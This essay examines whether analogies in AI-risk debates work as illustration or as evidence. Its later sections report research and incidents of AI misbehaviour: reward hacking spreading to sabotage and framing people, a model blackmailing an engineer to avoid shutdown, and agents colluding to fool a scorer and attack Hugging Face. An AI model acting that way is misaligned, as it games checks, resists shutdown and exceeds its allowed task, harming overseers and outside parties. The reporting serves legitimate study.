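The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of move in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), after a type of medieval castle. The castle had a tower on a mound, the motte, which was easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. People preferred to spend their time in the bailey, an enclosure beside it that they couldn't hold against a serious attack. Someone argues by *motte-and-bailey* if they assert a strong claim most of the time, defend only a modest one when challenged, and return to the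 strong one afterwards. Shackel's example is "morality is socially constructed", which can mean that societies shape people's beliefs about right and wrong, a claim that is easy to defend, or that nothing is really right or wrong.

Analogies make it easy to retreat from evidence to illustration because the same words can serve as either. A speaker might tell audiences that AI will turn on us as home-raised chimpanzees do. If somebody asks how many such chimpanzees have attacked anyone, he can answer that he only meant them to illustrate how good behaviour can mislead, and then give the same talk with the same prediction a week later.

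### What else it could be

People can seem to shift between illustration and evidence when they aren't doing so. One person called Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story a lower bound, and different people called it "just a concrete example". Barnett complains that analogies give people false pictures whatever the speaker intends, so a speaker can mislead an audience without having shifted. Sometimes the critic is at fault, as when someone refutes the chimpanzee analogy and declares the whole case for AI risk refuted, though the analogy was only an illustration.

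| What happened | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| A motte-and-bailey | One person asserts the strong claim, defends only the modest one when challenged, then asserts the strong one again |
| A disagreement within one camp | Different people make the two claims, and each keeps to their own |
| An audience taking a picture for a model | The speaker makes only the modest claim, but listeners come away believing the strong one |
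| A critic taking an illustration for the whole argument | The speaker had already given other reasons, and the critic leaves them out |

It also helps to ask how far the speaker's confidence would fall if the comparison failed. Suppose she is 90% sure of a disaster, which is odds of 9 to 1, and thinks that the record of chimpanzees made those odds three times higher than they would otherwise be. (These numbers are invented.) If the chimpanzees turn out to be irrelevant, her odds should fall to

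$$\frac{9}{3} = 3 \text{ to } 1$$

which is 75%. If she says that she is still 90% sure, then either the chimpanzee was an illustration or she is being stubborn. The way to find out is to ask what the 90% depends on. Reasons that she gave before anyone criticised the comparison are more convincing here than reasons she finds afterwards.

Some speakers say what their analogy is for. Fortune quotes Hinton as saying that "the best way to understand it emotionally" is to picture ourselves with a very cute tiger cub. He separately put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". That estimate presumably doesn't depend on how dangerous tigers are.

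### Did parables replace the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book?

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on vague theory presented as parables. They say that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* either opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. By their count, the chapter on why training produces the wrong goals contains a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and over 1,400 words about a fictional company, Galvanic, training an AI called Mink. They found "effectively zero empirical research" in the chapter.

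The word counts show that the book contains a lot of fiction, but it also contains the argument, a good part of which is in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. There Yudkowsky and Soares make the literal claim that no simple, predictable relationship will hold between what developers think they are asking for, what they actually train an AI to do, the motives that develop inside it, and how it satisfies those motives once it has more power. Elsewhere they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and any of these motives would lead it to paint the barn. The AI is invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the maze with red doors, and it is no weaker without the aliens and Mink.

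So the parables haven't replaced the argument that training *could* produce the wrong motives. The charge that they replace argument is fairer when applied to the book's claim that acceptable motives are "vanishingly unlikely", which no parable can establish.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real AI systems in their online supplement. They list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming
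- several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
- the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are just what we would expect to see if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every case is recognisably human, since Hitler, for example, was a person. This is a serious objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the evidence, but it doesn't show that they have none. A few paragraphs later, Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares "present no evidence for their theory". By the end of the essay, they claim only that there is no "meaningful" empirical evidence, which is easier to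 defend. A careless user of analogies might shift between a strong claim and a modest one in the same way.

A blogger who estimates the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6% made a similar complaint. He thought the book was mostly well written, but disliked its habit of giving "metaphors and parables instead of arguments". In his view, it relied largely on evolution to show that AI would get strange goals, and mostly failed to address the differences between evolution and AI training. The supplement discusses those differences at length. He took most of the material for his review from it and recommended it to readers who wanted answers to objections. His complaint was mainly that the printed book left out the better arguments.

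Collier objects less to the parables than to "premises that aren't fully explained". She thinks the book's case depends on a rapid rise to superintelligence, which she reports gets only two sentences in the introduction. Her account also shows that the book contains arguments. Chapter 5 answers five objections to the claim that a superintelligence would kill us, including that it might trade with people, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them. She thinks some of the answers are good. She advises newcomers who want "the real argument" to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

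One of her criticisms is related to the question about confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 2 that people grow AI systems through training rather than craft them by hand, so we should expect the systems to have strange values. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AI. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Two separate reasons can support one conclusion, so adding the newer one isn't dishonest. But if he was already nearly certain without it, refuting it wouldn't lower his confidence much, and a reader of chapter 2 could easily think it would.

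Defenders of the book reply that it is for general readers, who need something concrete, and that it was not meant to settle insiders' arguments about the exact probability of doom. Someone at MIRI wrote that he mostly wanted his own words to scare policymakers and the public productively, "because they should in fact be scared". Stories are a reasonable way to explain a difficult idea, but general readers are the least likely to consult a long online supplement, so many of them will get the near-certain conclusion with the stories and without the fuller case.

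That is a fault, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey. When critics challenge the claim about AI's goals, Yudkowsky and Soares defend it as nearly certain instead of retreating to saying only that such goals are possible.

Soares came closer to a shift on Clearer Thinking. He retold the story of our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food and called it "one example" of how the helpfulness of today's AI "probably isn't going to carry over to the future". An example can merely illustrate, but "probably" makes this one part of a forecast, and moments later he stated a general rule: "You don't get what you train for." Within a few sentences, the comparison serves as both illustration and evidence. He didn't retreat from either use, though, so the most one can say is that a listener couldn't tell how much of the forecast depended on the comparison.

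### Shapes that pass the same test

The MIRI staff member who answered Christiano's point about tigers and breeding also quoted his own essay, which uses drawings to explain training. In the first drawing, teal lines stand for the tests an AI has to pass, and a black shape stands for the system its developers want. The next drawing shows several other black shapes that fit the lines just as well but are quite different elsewhere. He adds that if developers close the gaps between the lines, the shape may grow into the third dimension.

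This works very well as an explanation, since anyone can see that passing a test doesn't reveal which shape you have. But he also wrote that any particular goal developers hope for is "a very small target in a very large space", which is a claim about probability.

Zack Davis replied that the drawings leave out the most important thing about neural networks, which is that gradient descent doesn't pick among the shapes at random. Many settings of a network's parameters give the same function, and simpler functions tend to take up larger regions of the possible settings, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. If one of a dartboard's thousand patches covered nine-tenths of the board, most darts would land there. Davis wrote that whether the simplest function is misaligned is "the thing you have to explain".

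The staff member had anticipated this objection. He asked readers to imagine shapes that look simple on the screen but are strange in a dimension that nobody is testing. He also said he had pitched the drawings at middle-schoolers. Davis didn't think that excused them, and suggested that even children could understand a preference for simplicity from the example of a box behind a tree. If you see a bit of brown cardboard on each side of the trunk, you assume there is one box, although two matching boxes would look the same. He thought the real difficulty was that developers don't know which lines to draw, meaning which training data would lead to the behaviour they want.

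Davis and the staff member ended up closer to agreement. The staff member accepted that the bias towards simple functions is real and gives some hope, but thought it too weak to solve the problem. He agreed that developers don't know which lines to draw, and added that even perfect lines wouldn't be enough. Davis conceded that the bias doesn't eliminate the problem, but still thought the argument had to be about how networks generalise.

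In this exchange, the staff member answered the question about confidence honestly. He said that he had believed what he wrote and still did, with "slightly reduced confidence" after what he had since read. So the drawings had expressed a real claim about AI, although he could have said they were only for beginners.

It also contains a disagreement within one camp that a hasty reader could mistake for a motte-and-bailey. The staff member wrote that nobody had made a compelling case that developers know how to build such systems safely, and that he wasn't calling the problem hopeless. The first claim is far more modest than "vanishingly unlikely". But he had said at the start that he was speaking for himself and that, as far as he remembered, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen his answer.

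### From "parrot" to "never"

Skeptics can also shift from illustration to evidence, as with the phrase "stochastic parrot". In an interview with CNN (2023), Stuart Russell agreed that language models are stochastic but thought they were "more than just a parrot". A sheet of paper can sound intelligent because it carries an intelligent person's words, and Russell said nobody knew where language models fall between the paper and the person.

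Russell also described how a language model can fail at chess. By about the 18th move, the game may be unlike any in its training data, and the model makes a move that makes no sense. If a model only repeats, we should expect this whenever a situation is new enough. So the parrot analogy can be used to describe how a model works or to forecast what it will fail to do, and we can use only the forecast to judge whether the model is dangerous.

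A critic might say that chatbots are parrots and will therefore never solve a mathematical problem that people haven't already solved. When a model solves one, he replies that "parrot" only ever meant that the model doesn't understand what it writes. A month later, he dismisses a warning about AI-designed weapons, saying that a parrot can't invent anything. He is again using the analogy to predict what models can do, after defending it only as a description of them.

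This critic is invented, and it would be unfair to assume that real users of the phrase behave like him. Bender and Koller, for example, made predictions specific enough for later models' performance to disprove. A skeptic who says only that models lack understanding has nothing to take back when the models solve harder problems, even if other skeptics do.

### How often does it happen?

To find a rate, researchers would have to collect many comparisons, decide what each one was used for, and then follow the same speakers until somebody challenged them. Existing studies of the debate can show how much work this would take. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements,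 with no category for analogies.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and therefore impossible. Koçak and colleagues class this comparison as a definition and treat it as one of several premises that together support his conclusion. But he also argued that permanent safety would require extraordinarily complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. If he thinks that reason is enough, the comparison only illustrates his conclusion; otherwise, it is part of his evidence. The classification doesn't distinguish between illustration and evidence here.

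For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated and the language models had to infer it. This would be a problem for anyone counting shifts, because people arguing from analogy are most likely to leave out the premise that connects the familiar case to AI.

A much smaller exercise is possible with the ten quotations that Barnett listed near the start of his post. These are the rules for classifying them:

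1. Go by what the speaker was doing at the time, including the sentences before and after.
2. If the speaker draws a recommendation from the comparison, it guides a decision.
3. If the speaker offers it as a reason to believe something about AI, it is evidence. If it is one real case that shows only that something is possible, it is an existence proof.
4. If the claim would be just as well supported without it, it is an illustration, or an intuition pump if its main purpose is to draw out a judgement.
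5. If the words fit more than one job and nothing else decides between them, it stays undecided.

Context makes the most difference for Hinton's comparison. Barnett quotes him as saying that AI is like nuclear weapons, because in a nuclear war "we all lose", and the same is true if AI takes over. Hinton was using the comparison to argue for international cooperation, although the part Barnett quotes sounds like a claim about how destructive AI is. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023), he went on to say that since everyone is in the same boat, China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement. He made the same argument on PBS. The comparison therefore guides a decision, and it needs only a shared interest in avoiding the disaster. Hinton raised its weak point himself in the first interview, when explaining why he hadn't signed a letter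 calling for a pause in AI research. He said that it is very hard to check whether people in another country have really stopped.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the context shows how two more analogies were used. Wiblin compared future AI to octopuses that don't exist yet, then said it was no surprise that people's views differ, so he was using the comparison to explain their disagreement. Cotra brought up corporations after Wiblin asked why anyone should fear AI when nobody fears that the economy will rebel. She replied that many people do fear this, but that the economy scares her much less than AI because people understand it better and it has changed more slowly. Corporations are real cases that show something made of people can pursue its own ends, but she didn't base a forecast on them.

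Klein's image of summoning comes from a column reposted as *Ezra Klein on AI*. He first cited the survey with the 10% median and asked whether you would work on a technology you thought had that chance of wiping out humanity. He then said that the place to look for "apt metaphors" was fantasy novels and occult texts. The image of summoning makes readers feel how reckless the work would be, but the probability comes from the survey.

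| Speaker | Comparison | Job | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Superior aliens as slaves | Undecided | Could explain the problem or only alarm the listener |
| Rob Wiblin | Octopuses that don't exist yet | Illustration | Explains why views differ |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An unseen actress playing a character | Undecided | Explains that a chatbot's manner isn't its nature, but he adds that this could backfire as AI gets smarter |
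| Nate Soares | Apes and genetic fitness | Evidence | Supports a forecast that good behaviour won't carry over |
| Norbert Wiener | The sorcerer's apprentice | Illustration | Explains a problem of speed that he argues for separately |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nuclear war | Guides a decision | Leads to a call for agreement between China and the US |
| Joe Carlsmith | An engineered virus | Undecided | Could explain what losing control means or support a claim that containment gets harder |
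| Ajeya Cotra | Corporations | Existence proof | A real case, with no forecast drawn from it |
| Ezra Klein | Summoning a creature | Intuition pump | Draws out a judgement about the people doing it |
| SKLUUG, a pseudonymous writer | *The Terminator* | Undecided | Calls for action, but the film could be the reason or just a familiar picture |

Counting the existence proof, two of the ten analogies are evidence, but we can't infer from this that a fifth of all AI analogies are. The four undecided cases could raise the count to six. Even if Barnett had chosen the ten at random from all the comparisons ever made about AI, two out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true share.

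He listed ten examples he had come across, in a post complaining about how people use analogies, so the list isn't a random sample, although he called it random. None of the ten is a comparison that a skeptic offered to reassure anyone. The list also couldn't reveal a motte-and-bailey, however he had chosen it, because that takes at least two statements by the same person, with a challenge in between.

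## What changes when each comparison is given one job

Speakers who say at the start what a comparison is for can't later use it for something else without listeners noticing. For example, the claim that a chatbot trained to be friendly is like a chimpanzee raised in a home needs different wording depending on whether it is meant to explain, suggest, persuade or prove.

### One argument written four ways

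As an explanation, it might read:

> Something can behave well without sharing our motives. A chimpanzee raised in a family home may be gentle for years for reasons of its own, and those reasons may not last. A chatbot trained to be friendly could be like that, but whether any chatbot is remains a separate question.

This commits its author only to distinguishing behaviour from motives and to finding other reasons for any warning that follows. It doesn't matter here that golden retrievers turn out well, that gradient descent is unlike upbringing, or that many home-raised chimpanzees may never have attacked anyone. A fair objection would be that the comparison leads listeners to expect chatbots to lose their tempers.

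The hypothesis leaves out the chimpanzee:

> Developers reward a model for behaving well in situations they thought of. In a kind of situation that its training didn't cover, such as days of unsupervised work on a computer, a model that passed its tests will misbehave much more often than it did in those tests. I am wrong if models from several developers behave as well in such situations as they did in their tests.

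No fact about apes can count against this hypothesis, but experiments could contradict the result it predicts. People often make the weaker claim that good behaviour in training *may not* carry over to new situations, which a single failure by a single model would prove right.

To pump an intuition, the author needs the animal back:

> Your friends have raised a chimpanzee from birth. It has never hurt anyone, and it is now stronger than any of them. They suggest leaving your baby alone with it for the afternoon. You would refuse despite its spotless record. Then why does a spotless record persuade you to let a chatbot run a hospital?

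Objecting that these friends don't exist, or asking for statistics, would be irrelevant. But the author is now claiming that your refusal depends on something a chatbot has too. The golden retriever is a good objection to this version, since its record is also spotless. One possible answer to the closing question is that developers can test a chatbot in thousands of simulated emergencies before any hospital uses it.

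Written out as evidence, the comparison has gaps:

> Of the $N$ recorded chimpanzees that people raised at home, $k$ seriously injured someone after years of good behaviour, because their upbringing had left inherited impulses in place. Training likewise leaves a chatbot's earlier dispositions in place, because $R$. Your probability that a friendly chatbot will turn on people should therefore rise from $p$ to $q$.

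The author has to fill in all five letters and count the chimpanzees without favouring the violent ones. This version is meant only to change a probability, so "analogies prove nothing" is a poor objection to it. Denying $R$ is a much better objection, but $R$ is a claim about what training does to chatbots, and researchers can study that without the chimpanzee comparison.

### Testing the hypothesis on AI systems

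*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes how developers rely on the assumption that a model that learns good behaviour in training will also behave well in real situations. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a misaligned model on human ratings in the standard way. As the hypothesis predicts, the model then behaved well in chat tests but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

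Other experiments concern *reward hacking*, earning a reward in a way that developers didn't intend, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on coding tasks became misaligned much more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the models going on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research.

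Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that honest solutions would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested them in situations unrelated to programming. In one, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand its role if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it has a chance to frame somebody. Bad behavior increased across the tests in models that had learned to cheat, but not in those that went through training without learning to.

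An inoculation prompt made a large difference. When the instructions during training included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still cheated but were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never had. (Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.)

Meta had already trained this model to behave well, and brief training in cheating at programming tasks undid some of that good behaviour in quite different situations. This only partly supports the hypothesis. Because the later training rewarded bad behaviour, the experiment is better evidence that bad behaviour can spread than that good behaviour fails to spread.

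Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model's answers were then favorable to reward hacking, even when it was challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Its answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. They attribute this to documents being able to create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

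### Findings that count against it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that produced the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. The test put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it. Anthropic also warns that training a model on situations like those in a test can suppress the behaviour there without making the model reliable elsewhere, so a perfect score on one test doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

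Good behaviour can spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes rewarding models for beneficial traits and reports "meaningful alignment generalization". In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. This substantially reduced the kind of misbehaviour that the blackmail test measures. They also found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had seen earlier. As the hypothesis would lead us to expect, alignment training alone didn't determine the models' values, but developers could influence them through the choice of earlier documents.

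The spread of bad behaviour also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal values that a model produces for different questions before any harmful training. The further a question was from the harmful examples, the less the training affected the model's answer. This counts against the idea that a little bad training corrupts a model completely. But if the effects of good training also fade with distance, that would support the hypothesis.

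### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to work separately, but they found an improvised message board where agents were sharing ways to cheat in their hacking test. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack. The agents' instructions clearly ruled out cheating. The investigators concluded that agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway.

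OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already cheated in elaborate ways during training and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that teaching agents to collaborate on shared tasks led them to make unauthorised contact with agents working on other tasks. On this account, much of what carried over from training was behaviour that OpenAI had rewarded by mistake, so the incident wasn't simply a case of good behaviour failing to carry over. The outside investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or check OpenAI's report, so this explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

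Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that, in preliminary experiments, when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use, its tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is good news for customers, but it also supports the hypothesis, because if a model's behaviour can change a hundredfold with its surroundings, good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

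Cotra, who had offered the chimpanzee comparison three years earlier, was one of the investigators. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas she had assumed they wanted the answers to their tasks. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group, whereas she had assumed that a few agents broke out separately. The chimpanzee comparison describes one animal in one house, and it doesn't suggest either behaviour.

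### One war and wars in general

One critic of the evolution analogy uses casualty estimates to explain why evidence like this should count for more than distant comparisons. If you had to guess how many people the next war will kill, without knowing who will fight it, past wars would be a reasonable place to start. But if you wanted the death toll of a particular war and had reports from it, even very uncertain ones, it would be absurd to rely on wars in general.

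A simple formula shows how the balance shifts. Suppose you have one estimate from a distant comparison and another from direct evidence, neither leans too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_d$ be the typical sizes of those errors, measured in powers of ten. The most accurate weighted average gives the comparison a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_d^2}$$

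In the table, the estimate from wars in general is typically wrong by a factor of 100, so $\sigma_c$ is 2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Typical error of the direct evidence | Weight on wars in general |
|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 2% |
| A factor of 10 | 20% |
| A factor of 100 | 50% |

For example, the critic says that in 2015 he expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have goals that people could easily observe, because intelligence and goals seem to go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

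Direct evidence is less useful when it comes from too early a stage. The death toll from the first week of a war is a poor guide to the total if a dozen other countries later join in. Experiments on today's models are similarly weak evidence about systems far more capable than people, which could have options that no current model has and be better at recognising tests. The error in the direct evidence is therefore larger, and the formula gives more weight to the distant comparison.

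That doesn't make the comparison accurate, since chimpanzees are hardly a better guide to such systems than today's models are. If the estimates based on chimpanzees and on today's models were both typically wrong by a factor of 10,000, each would get half the weight, and their average would still typically be wrong by a factor of nearly 700. It is therefore more sensible to be very unsure than to adopt the estimate based on chimpanzees.

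Cotra's reaction to the incident went far beyond the direct evidence. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The incident was clearly much worse than the earlier cases, but nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance to a takeover, so her percentage is more an expression of alarm than a measurement.

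Sometimes an analogy is the best evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche clay pots from Peru. Potters there today use similar marks to identify their own pots when several people share a kiln, so the ancient marks probably showed ownership too. Archaeologists can't ask the Moche whether this is right, but AI researchers can use each more capable model to check whether what they learned from weaker ones still holds.

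### Can anyone keep the jobs apart?

The encyclopedia also raises a difficulty that philosophers and historians such as Thomas Kuhn have pointed out, which is that discovery and justification often blend. For example, in 1934 a pharmacologist called Schaumann was testing new compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. The curved tails led him to guess that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and they were also a reason to believe that it did. Tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

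That is a good objection to insisting that a comparison can only do one job. But Schaumann could still say how much he had learned from the tails and how much from the later tests. Someone who takes a hypothesis from the chimpanzee comparison can do the same. If the comparison moved their probability from 10% to 12% and experiments then moved it to 40%, the 40% already includes the comparison's effect, and citing the chimpanzees again to support it would count them twice.

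A comparison can also influence which experiments people run, and that influence is harder to correct. A laboratory that pictures AI as a single animal in a house might test its models one at a time and never find out what a thousand of them do together.

Another objection, which one of Barnett's readers took from Hofstadter, is that nobody can have even a single thought without analogies. Another reader pointed out that AI researchers' own vocabulary is full of them, including "neural network", "reward" and "attention". Even if Hofstadter is right, his claim is about thinking, and the encyclopedia treats analogical thinking as broader than analogical *argument*. People who think of chimpanzees can still say whether their conclusion depends on the comparison. One AI researcher, told that a post of theirs was full of analogies, replied that they could restate every one in something like computer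 code, which would make the analogies shorthand.

A rule about analogies could also do harm. One commenter warned that if people have to justify a form of argument or face disapproval for using it, they will mostly stop using it, even where it would have helped. This is the strongest reason for keeping the rule undemanding. Someone offering an illustration can simply say "just to illustrate" and should not have to defend it as if it were evidence. Only people who want a comparison to change a probability estimate should have to give numbers and a mechanism.

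The public is a harder case. Several of Barnett's readers argued that most people need something concrete, and one doubted that a message about AI risk could be vivid, short and clear without an analogy. The critic who wrote about wars would rather give people nothing than a false sense of understanding. He says that if someone asks what motion in space is like, the right answer is that it isn't like anything they know. He admits in a footnote that a better answer is to spend fifty hours playing a video game that simulates rockets.

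His footnote suggests informing the public without an analogy, by showing people the thing itself. In 2023 Cotra had to use an animal as an analogy. Since August 2026 she could say that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to talk to each other when their developer had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them joined an attack on another company. This example is real, concrete and short. But OpenAI calls it an outlier, and using it to suggest that most agents behave this way would be generalising from one case, as people do with the chimpanzee.
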